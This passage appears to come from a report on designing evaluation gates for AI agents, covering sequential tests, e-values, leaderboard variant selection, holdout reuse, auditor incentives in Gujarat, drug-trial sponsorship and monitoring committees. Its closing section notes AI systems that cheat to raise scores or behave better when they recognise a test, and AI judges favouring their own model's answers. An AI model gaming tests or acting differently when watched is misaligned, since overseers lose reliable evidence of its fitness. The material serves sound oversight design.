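Now suppose the vendor can check the accumulated results at intervals and ask for promotion as soon as they pass a test with a 5 per cent false-pass rate. Each look gives an unfit agent another chance to pass. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that, for normally distributed data and ten evenly spaced looks, the false-pass rate rises from 5 to about 19 per cent. Ten tests on separate data would raise it to 40 per cent, but successive looks share most of their data, so their results tend to agree.

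One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07 per cent at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent. The protocol must state the number and timing of the looks beforehand. If a vendor fails the tenth look and is given an eleventh, the 5 per cent rate is no longer guaranteed.

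A gate based only on recent cases is much weaker, because earlier failures stop counting. For example, a rule might promote an agent after any 50 clean cases in a row. An agent with an error rate of 5.8 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing on its first 50 cases. If the vendor keeps running it without improving it, the agent will produce such a run after about 330 cases on average, and has about a 96 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 cases.

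### A test that stays valid whenever it stops

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) starts from the same problem. A deployed system produces results continuously, and ordinary tests lose their guarantees if someone looks at the results to decide when to stop. An evaluator can instead keep a running measure of evidence, based on *e-values*, and check it after every case. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

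Here the hypothesis is that the agent is unfit, with an error rate of 2 per cent or more. A bettor starts with $1 and stakes all of it on each case. A clean case multiplies the money by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and an error multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. Each factor is the probability of the outcome at a 0.5 per cent error rate divided by its probability at the 2 per cent limit. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes this likelihood ratio as the simplest e-value.

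If the agent's error rate is exactly 2 per cent, the average factor is 0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the bettor loses on average. The shop promotes the agent when the bettor's money reaches $20.

Nobody can expect to profit from a fair game by choosing when to leave. If the chance of turning $1 into $20 were greater than 5 per cent, a bettor who always left at $20 would profit on average. The chance that an unfit agent ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, however long it works and however often the vendor checks. This is an instance of *Ville's inequality*, under which the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, review the wider family of methods, whose guarantees hold when an experimenter stops or continues for any reason.

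Reaching 20 takes 198 clean cases, plus about 91 more for each error. The table compares this test with one whose length and permitted number of errors the shop fixes in advance. Its case counts include the errors.

| Errors | Cases needed, plan fixed in advance | Cases needed, stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 198 |
| 1 | 236 | 290 |
| 2 | 313 | 382 |

An agent with no errors needs 49 more cases to pass if the test can be stopped at any time, but the agent from the previous example, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, then has less than one chance in 100,000 of ever passing.

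The choice of 0.5 per cent affects how quickly good agents pass. An agent whose true rate is 0.5 per cent needs about 370 cases on average to pass. One with a rate of 1.5 per cent also meets the shop's limit, but it will probably never pass, because these bets lose money over time when the rate is above about 1.1 per cent. The shop could let the vendor choose the figure, as long as the vendor does so before seeing the cases, because every choice keeps the game fair or unfavourable for an unfit agent.

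The threshold of 20 is also somewhat cautious. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an evaluator who commits to a maximum number of cases can use a lower threshold. The evaluator can still stop early, but may lose the guarantee by continuing past the maximum.

Resetting the money to $1 after a bad run would defeat the test, because every reset gives an unfit agent another chance, of up to 5 per cent, of passing. Changing the agent during the test would also defeat it. Reaching $20 is evidence against the claim that every case carried at least a 2 per cent chance of error, so a vendor could run a careful, expensive version for the first 198 cases and replace it with a cheaper one on the day of promotion. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that Ville's inequality alone does not justify changing the later experiment.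 The evidence should therefore apply only to the version tested, as it does in Shajari's design.

The shop can use the same method for demotion by reversing the factors, so that an error multiplies the money by 4 and a clean case multiplies it by about 0.985. Starting from $1, three errors within 79 cases are enough to reach $20. But after 200 clean cases the bettor has only about 5 cents left, and reaching $20 would take five errors in quick succession. Resetting the money regularly makes the demotion test faster but causes more false alarms, which the shop can accept more easily for demotion than for promotion.

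### Choosing among versions

A vendor can also test many versions once each. If twenty unfit versions each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The vendor can then submit a version that passed, with an accurate report of its test, even though the version is unfit.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. The study used 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

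Some providers tested several private variants and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues observed none from academic laboratories. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

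Each score depends partly on luck because it is based on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores is too high on average. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operator. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

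The operator, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It replied that any provider could test private variants, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that the two copies' scores differed by no more than the expected noise. It also objected to a simulation in which selection added many points, because the gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for that simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

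The copies' scores differed only by noise, as Arena says, but a provider can exploit that noise by publishing the higher score. If the published margins of about 21 points on each copy are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Narrower margins would shrink the bias in proportion, which helps to explain Arena's lower figure. Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. When variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, but no one can tell how much from the votes that picked the winner.

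New votes collected after the winner is chosen can remove the bias that comes from picking the highest-scoring variant. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) says that providers may test several variants, and it marks the winner's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release. How well this works depends on whether the final score still includes the old votes. A score from new votes alone would have none of this bias, but if the old votes were pooled with twice as many new ones, about a third of it would remain.

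Arena has also tightened its rules on matching the tested model to the released one. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was customised to suit human preferences. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a provider that wants a score at an early release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

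Singh and colleagues had asked the leaderboard to go further by publishing every private score and strictly limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's current rules still let providers see private results and withdraw a variant, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records no limit on the number of private variants between late April and late October 2026.

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a vendor has tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead no longer holds. The answer depends on how alike the versions are, because near-identical versions mostly get the same questions right and wrong. In their scenarios, 27 related versions require the same threshold as between 5 and 19 independent ones. The 64 per cent figure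 above is therefore too high for twenty closely related versions tested on the same cases.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed sets of questions. Of 394 claims that one provider's model beat the next provider's, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden selection. The top model's lead passed the ordinary test. If its provider had tried 27 versions, the lead would count as evidence only if the scores of every pair of versions had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after a fuller adjustment. Nobody outside the company can check that correlation. They add that declaring the number of versions isn't enough, because their guarantee holds only if the provider also fixed the candidates before seeing any benchmark results.

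Unlike a leaderboard's readers, the shop can make the vendor register every version before testing. It could then divide the 5 per cent false-pass rate among twenty registered versions, leaving 0.25 per cent for each. A version would then need 297 clean cases instead of 149. For the test that can stop at any time, the threshold would rise from 20 to 400, which would take 395 clean cases to reach. Both corrections are valid no matter how similar the versions are.

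The shop could instead let the vendor choose its best version by any method and then test that version on 149 new cases. This costs the least and places no limit on private development. It works only if the vendor gets one attempt, or if the shop counts every failed attempt toward the number permitted.

### Reusing a reference set

Establishing the right answer to each new case can be expensive, so an evaluator may repeatedly use a *reference set*, a collection of cases with known correct answers that it hides from the system being judged. Reuse is risky because every score reveals something about the answers. If the set has 250 yes-or-no cases and the evaluator reports exact scores, a vendor that changes one answer at a time can work out all 250 answers in 251 submissions.

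Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack. The participant submits sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score above 50 per cent, and answers each case by majority vote among them. The final answers score well on the reference set although they reflect no knowledge of the subject. The gain grows with the square root of k/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of cases. By a rough calculation, 25 submissions against 250 cases would raise the score from 50 to about 57 per cent. The participant doesn't need to see the cases, because its program can derive its guesses from the text of each one.

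Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. This hides the small random differences that the attack depends on. In the worst case, the error in the displayed best score grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, so even thousands of submissions add little error. The Ladder also did almost no harm to honest participants, since the rankings barely changed when Blum and Hardt used it to rerun a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams.

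The guarantee covers only the best score so far. It assumes that the cases are independent draws from the work in question and that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A vendor that submits through several resellers would have the same advantage as a participant with several accounts. The practical version that Blum and Hardt tested sets its margin automatically with a significance test, which they call mainly heuristic.

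The Ladder's guarantee is also weak at sample sizes realistic for a gate. Under its theorem, reporting the best score among twenty submissions to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes roughly 240,000 cases. Testing each submission on its own set of about 1,340 new cases would be at least as accurate and take about 27,000 in all. The theorem describes the worst case, and the Ladder does far better in experiments, but it is proven to need fewer cases than this alternative only when there are nearly two hundred submissions or more.

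Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The vendor would have a practice set, and the evaluator would keep a separate reference set. When the vendor reports a score on the practice set, the evaluator compares it with the system's score on the reference set. If the two are close, the evaluator confirms only that. If they aren't, the vendor has probably fitted its system to the practice cases, and the evaluator reports the reference score with random noise added.

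Confirmations reveal very little, so the number of questions the evaluator can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the reference set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) limits the number of answers about poor fits to a number proportional to the square of the set's size. Once the vendor reaches that limit, the evaluator needs a new set. Like the Ladder, this method assumes independent draws from a single population, so it doesn't protect against a change in the kind of claims customers make.

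A gate can reveal even less than these methods do, because the evaluator needs to report only pass or fail. Dwork and colleagues show that short answers limit how much later choices can depend on the data. If the evaluator replies "fail" until the first pass and then retires the set, the vendor receives the same reply every time before that pass, so the results cannot have guided its choice of versions. The twenty-version correction therefore applies unchanged, and one set of 297 cases can be used for twenty attempts with an overall false-pass rate of at most 5 per cent.

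This holds only if the vendor learns nothing about the cases except the verdict. An AI agent has to read a case to handle it, and if the agent runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can keep a copy of the case. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models could collect every prompt that Chatbot Arena sent them. They collected 5.9 per cent of all prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4 per cent with three.

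They also found that when they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, and that the result therefore isn't evidence about its own leaderboard. But a gate's reference set is also fixed, so training on similar data could raise an agent's score there too. The evaluator should run the agent where the vendor can't retain the cases, or retire each case after one use.

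### When an unfit product is worth submitting

So far the false-pass rate has been set by convention. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) derives it from the applicant's incentives. In the paper's example, a drug company pays $10 million for a trial that 5 per cent of ineffective drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones pass. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million, so it does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million, so it applies.

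The test is the same in both cases, but the mix of applicants differs. If there are twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one and all of them enter trials, 56 per cent of approved drugs will be ineffective. A 5 per cent false-pass rate therefore doesn't mean that 95 per cent of promoted systems are fit.

An applicant can expect to profit from submitting an unfit product when α × G > C, where α is the false-pass rate, G is the gain from promotion and C is the cost of the test. Testing software is cheap. If a test costs the vendor $100 and promotion is worth $100,000, the false-pass rate must be below 0.1 per cent to deter a vendor that knows its agent is unfit. The shop would then need 342 clean cases instead of 149, or 455 with the test that can stop at any time.

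The shop can also change C and G. With a false-pass rate of 5 per cent, a fee above $5,000 would deter the same vendor but might also deter a small company with a good agent. If the shop pays for the test, C is zero and an unfit agent is worth submitting at any false-pass rate above zero. Fast demotion reduces G. If the $100,000 is a year's income and the shop would detect an unfit agent within a month, the gain falls to about $8,300, and a false-pass rate of 1.2 per cent is low enough to deter the vendor.

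Bates and colleagues let the reward grow with the evidence. The applicant pays for a trial and receives a licence that caps its earnings at an amount set by the result. They prove that the cap leaves unfit applicants with no expected profit if and only if the cap divided by the cost of the trial is an e-value. The bettor's money from the refund example can therefore set the cap. A vendor that pays $100 for the test could earn up to $2,000 from the promoted agent after 198 clean cases and up to $100,000 after 455. This kind of gate widens permissions gradually, so the vendor has no single threshold to aim at.

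In their model, Bates and colleagues assume that the applicant knows the quality of its product, wants to maximise its expected profit and can't secretly affect the trial's outcome. Risk aversion makes unfit applicants even less likely to apply, though it may also discourage some fit ones. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies risk-averse applicants in a game where the regulator announces the test and the applicant then decides whether to submit. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the model to experiments that change as results arrive.

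### When the record misses errors

That last assumption matters most, and all the results above depend on some form of it. The formulas use recorded errors. If reviewers catch only a quarter of the errors, an agent that gets 4 per cent of refunds wrong has a recorded error rate of 1 per cent, which is below the shop's limit of 2 per cent.

Such an agent has a 3.2 per cent chance of passing the 342-case test, which the shop designed for a false-pass rate of 0.1 per cent. With $100,000 at stake, each $100 attempt is worth about $3,200 to the vendor. The test that can stop at any time does even worse. At a recorded rate of 1 per cent, the bettor gains slightly on average, so the agent becomes more likely to pass wrongly as cases accumulate and is certain to do so eventually, after about 2,500 cases on average.

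If reliable seeded checks show that reviewers catch at least a quarter of errors, the shop can lower the limit on recorded errors from 2 to 0.5 per cent, which raises the number of clean cases needed in the fixed test from 149 to 598. This correction assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss any error. If the vendor can decide which errors enter the record, it can produce a clean record as easily for a bad agent as for a good one, and the shop cannot distinguish them however many cases it tests.

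## Field studies of human auditors and trial sponsors: what changes when the judged party pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported far less pollution than there was. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities to a different arrangement. Medicine has far more data on evaluations paid for by an interested party, but nobody randomly assigns sponsors to drug trials, so those data are harder to interpret.

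### The old audit system

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired an audit firm, which had to visit in three seasons, sample the air and water, and report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme had several safeguards. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report.

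But a plant could still shop for an auditor who would give it a good report, and auditors could win business by being lenient and cheap. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

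### What the experiment changed

The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these *back-checks* (second, unannounced measurements of cases the evaluator has already reported on) could happen, but not where.
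- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The accuracy formula averaged the differences between the two sets of readings across pollutants, so an auditor who reported one pollutant too low and another too high could have appeared accurate. Anyone who pays AI evaluators for accuracy should count errors in each direction separately.

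### Effect on the reports

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules. Auditors at those plants had reported 73 per cent of airborne particle readings as between three quarters of the legal limit and the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. Only 19 per cent of the back-check readings fell in that range. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent were. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had, perhaps because it was cheaper to invent a reading just under the limit than to document a very clean plant.

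The next table covers all the pollutants. Its figures for the new rules come from adding up the study's regression estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plant chooses and pays | Random assignment, central fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors under the new rules still reported 39 per cent of readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

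Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on better auditors joining the scheme. A similar comparison that also used the back-checks found an effect in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Even a testing firm that an operator hires for its good reputation may therefore report differently on a client that can dismiss it.

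### Effect on pollution

In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. This result is less secure than the one on reporting, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated difference to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations and also had high readings for other pollutants.

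The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was also most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where a bad report had serious consequences. Similarly, an accurate score gives a vendor little reason to improve its agent if the operator never demotes the agent.

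The scheme also failed to get audits from about 30 per cent of plants in a given year, despite the possible penalties, and the new rules didn't clearly change that. The researchers found signs that, under the old rules, the plants that submitted no audit included especially dirty ones. An AI gate can treat a missing evaluation as a failed one, so that a vendor can't keep a permission by avoiding the test.

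### Which parts of the package mattered

The treated plants received the new rules as a single package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some parts to fail on their own. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, auditors would still get work by being known for leniency. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

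Auditors reported higher pollution at treated plants from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the accuracy bonus can't explain the whole effect. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at those plants rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers take this as evidence that the bonus had its own effect, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how pollution was changing over time. They had also just reassigned the auditors and shown them how the formula scored their first-year readings, and either step could have contributed to the increase.

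Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks alone make audits more accurate. When the colleges began checking plants that still chose and paid their auditors under the old rules, audit firms whose clients had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at such plants. The firms had presumably realised that someone might now check their work there too.

The higher fee probably served more to cover costs than to reward the auditors. Audit firms received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old rules, but the researchers estimate that measuring properly cost the firms about 26,000 rupees more.

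An operator that adopts only the central fund or only random assignment therefore can't expect the 80 per cent reduction. The study also lasted just two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Sponsors and drug trials

In medicine, the company that makes a drug often pays for the trial that tests it. Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research, published a review comparing such trials with trials that had other funding. The review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

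Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). For example, if 60 of 100 independently funded studies were favourable, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. There were too few data to tell whether findings on side effects also differed.

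Lundh and colleagues attribute the difference to bias. One of them, Lisa Bero, told Medical Xpress that the review provided "definitive evidence" of it (*Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017). But the difference could also arise if companies were good at choosing what to test. A company spending its own money on a trial has reason to pick a drug that early results suggest will work, whereas a university might test a less promising idea because the question is interesting.

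The reviewers found no difference between the two kinds of study in how they randomised patients, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. The sponsored studies did better at blinding, or keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. Doing well on these usual checks for bias doesn't show that companies simply choose well, because a company can influence a result before any of the checks apply. It could, for instance, test its drug against a weak competitor in an otherwise impeccable trial. The reviewers note that a sponsor can also affect a study through the framing of the question, the analysis and the spin in the conclusions.

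Comparing results with conclusions is a better way to tell the explanations apart. A company that chose better drugs should get better results, but its conclusions should still match those results. Results and conclusions agreed 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. This suggests bias in the write-up, although the figure comes from only six papers and doesn't show that the results themselves were biased.

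More recent data are similarly ambiguous. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among 409 highly cited trials with industry funding, results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The share was 93 per cent when only company staff analysed the data and 87 per cent in other trials, a difference that could be due to chance.

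The pattern partly reverses in animal research. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger effects in those without industry money. The sponsored studies were still more likely to draw favourable conclusions (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though this difference too could be chance. They may have found smaller effects because companies use animal studies to decide whether to pay for expensive human trials, so an inflated result would cost them money. By the same logic, a vendor's private tests may be more reliable than those it commissions to win a promotion.

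The back-checks in Gujarat measured the same plants that the auditors had reported on, so they could show whether a favorable report was false or the plant was clean. The Cochrane review had no such second measurement. An operator that suspects a vendor's evaluator is too lenient can get a second measurement by having someone else rescore a sample of the same cases.

### When outside scoring changes the result

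In many trials, doctors at each hospital decide whether a patient has had an outcome such as a heart attack. Some trials then send the records to a central committee, which judges each event without knowing which treatment the patient received. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) covers 47 trials in which both the hospitals and a committee had judged subjective outcomes. On average, the estimated treatment effect was the same with either set of judgements.

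This suggests that outside scoring often makes no difference to a comparison. If doctors don't know who got the drug, their mistakes should be about equally common in both groups. But the reviewers found that the effect of central scoring varied with whether the hospital assessors were blinded and with how events reached the committee. They suggest that committees may matter most when assessors know the treatment and could easily misjudge the outcome. A vendor's employee who scores a refund agent resembles an unblinded assessor, because the employee knows which answer the company wants.

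The average result also applies less well to a gate with a fixed threshold. Suppose a refund agent makes errors in 3 per cent of cases when working alone and 1.5 per cent when an employee approves its refunds. A scorer who misses half of the errors in each group would record 1.5 and 0.75 per cent. The agent would still appear to make twice as many errors when working alone. But if the shop set a limit of 2 per cent, the agent would pass even though its true error rate when working alone is above the limit.

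A central committee also depends on what hospitals send it. If they send only the events they have recognised, the committee can reject false alarms but can't find the events they missed. An outside firm that scored only the refunds customers complained about would likewise miss mistaken refunds that customers were happy to keep.

### The data monitoring committee

Drug trials can also use a data monitoring committee to stop the sponsor from choosing a convenient moment to look at the results. The committee is a group of experts who review the results while the trial is running and advise the sponsor whether to continue it. The idea dates from 1967, when an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health recognised that the people running a trial could not be expected to judge its early results objectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how such committees should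 work in its draft, non-binding guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

The sponsor, the trial's steering committee or both choose the members of the data monitoring committee, who usually include doctors from the relevant specialty and a statistician. Members should have no other role in the trial and, apart from their pay for serving, no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable.

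A written charter states when the committee will meet, what data it will see and what it may recommend. A statistical plan sets the criteria for stopping early and limits the risk of a false positive from repeated looks at the data. Either the sponsor or the committee can draft the charter, but both should agree to it before anyone analyses interim results, and preferably before the first patient joins.

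An independent statistician prepares the comparison between treatment groups, and only the committee and the statisticians who do this work should see it. The sponsor can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and missing data, but leaves before the committee discusses the comparison in a closed session. The restriction should apply even when the groups are labelled only A and B, because anyone who sees the figures may guess which group is which.

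The committee most often recommends that the trial continue as designed. It can also recommend changes, a temporary halt to enrolment, or ending the trial because the treatment is harmful, clearly works or is very unlikely to prove effective. It usually needs less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, much as a gate should need less evidence to demote an AI system than to promote it. The committee should not redesign the trial after seeing the results. It also should not decide whether individual patients had a heart attack, because it knows which treatment each group received. A separate, blinded committee can do that.

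The sponsor decides whether to accept the committee's recommendation. If the committee recommends a change, it should give the sponsor only the data needed to decide, so that the remaining results stay confidential in case the trial continues. If the recommendation concerns serious side effects, the sponsor must check whether it has to report them to the FDA. The agency can also ask for the committee's records after the trial ends.

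During a refund agent's trial, the vendor would see how many claims the agent had handled and whether the software was working, but not the agent's error rate. A small committee would compare the agent's unattended refunds with those that employees approved, and could recommend a promotion, a demotion or more testing. If the committee told the vendor only "continue" until the evidence met the agreed standard, the vendor would learn as little as it does from a reference set scored only pass or fail.

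Calling such a committee independent is questionable, because the sponsor helps choose its members and pays them. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for financial independence, it would score 2 out of 3 at best. A sponsor could pick people it expected to be agreeable, and members who hope for future appointments might hesitate to recommend stopping a promising drug. But the FDA acknowledges that the people who know most about a treatment have often worked with its sponsor, so a very strict rule on independence would exclude some of the best-informed candidates.

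Under this design, the sponsor can't watch the results and stop the trial at a favourable point, and a charter agreed beforehand makes it harder for either side to change the rules once results arrive. But the committee can't correct a convenient research question or a weak comparison, because the sponsor chose those earlier. It also can't force the sponsor to stop the trial. The guidance describes how committees should operate but doesn't measure how well they resist pressure.

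An AI gate could improve on this model in two ways. The operator or a regulator could appoint the committee instead of the vendor, and the gate could treat a recommendation to demote as binding until someone other than the vendor overrules it in writing. An operator that also sells the agent would be in the same position as the drug sponsor if it appointed the committee itself.

### From factories and hospitals to AI gates

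A testing firm that depends on repeat business from AI vendors has much the same incentives as an auditor in Gujarat. An operator can look for the same warning signs, such as fees too low to cover the tests or a cluster of scores just inside the threshold. If the limit is 2 per cent and most vendors' reports show error rates between 1.7 and 1.9 per cent, the operator has reason to check the scores. They may still be accurate, because a vendor has little reason to keep improving an agent once it passes. In Gujarat, only the back-checks ruled out that kind of innocent explanation.

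Back-checks are easy to adapt to refunds. If an evaluator has scored 250 cases, the shop can have someone else rescore 50 chosen at random, using the payment ledger and calls to customers. If the first evaluator passed ten wrong refunds as correct, the sample has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The second evaluator should not use the same AI judge as the first. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same measuring methods, so the back-checks would have missed any fault in those methods.

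Refunds are harder to judge than smoke readings, which have a unit and a legal limit. Two honest people can disagree about whether a damaged kettle qualified for a refund. Before paying evaluators for accuracy, the shop should find out how often two evaluators with no stake in the result disagree. Otherwise, it may punish ordinary differences of opinion or teach evaluators to guess what the back-checker will say.

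Random assignment needs a pool of competent and sufficiently different evaluators. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. With only three qualified testing firms, a vendor could cultivate all of them. Choosing at random among AI judges that share a bias doesn't help either. An AI judge also has no income to protect, so a flat fee can't make it more honest and can only affect the people who select, configure and report on it.

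The Gujarat reform also relied on a public regulator, whose letter required plants to use the assigned auditor, while the researchers supplied the money. A shop can write similar terms into its contract with a small vendor, but a large AI company might refuse them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. The Gujarat experiment supports the idea of such a fund but doesn't show how to make companies contribute.

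The biggest difference between industrial plants and AI systems is how quickly the judged party can adapt. Plants in Gujarat knew their audit dates and could run their pollution controls harder on the day, but a plant can't rebuild its water treatment between samples. An AI agent that recognises a test can change its behaviour within a single conversation, and its vendor can rewrite its instructions overnight. A back-check ten days later might then measure what is in effect a different agent.

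Unlike the regulator, the shop can have a second evaluator examine exactly the same case, because a refund stays in the records. Pollution varies from day to day, so the regulator's back-checkers could never measure quite the same smoke as the auditors. The shop should draw the sample only after the agent has finished the work, so that the agent can't tell while handling a claim whether anyone will check it. The sample should come from ordinary cases whose records neither the agent nor the vendor can alter.

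## Tests and incidents in which AI systems affected their own scores

An AI judge can score a system too generously if the two share a model, training data or program code, even though the judge, unlike Gujarat's auditors, has no client to lose. The system can also raise its own score by cheating, or by behaving better when it recognises a test.

### Judges that favour their own model

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions that practising US physicians had asked online. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without knowing which model had written which.

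The researchers measured bias as how many places higher each judge ranked its own model's answer than the other seven judges did on average. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own model's answers, even judges whose answers were among the weakest. Because the ranks from one to eight average 4.5, this bias means that judges placed their own answers at about 3.4 on average, while the others placed the same answers at about 4.7.

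The main test found the bias even with the models' names hidden, so hiding them doesn't solve the problem. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. The bias was smaller in consultations between an AI doctor and a simulated patient, at between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

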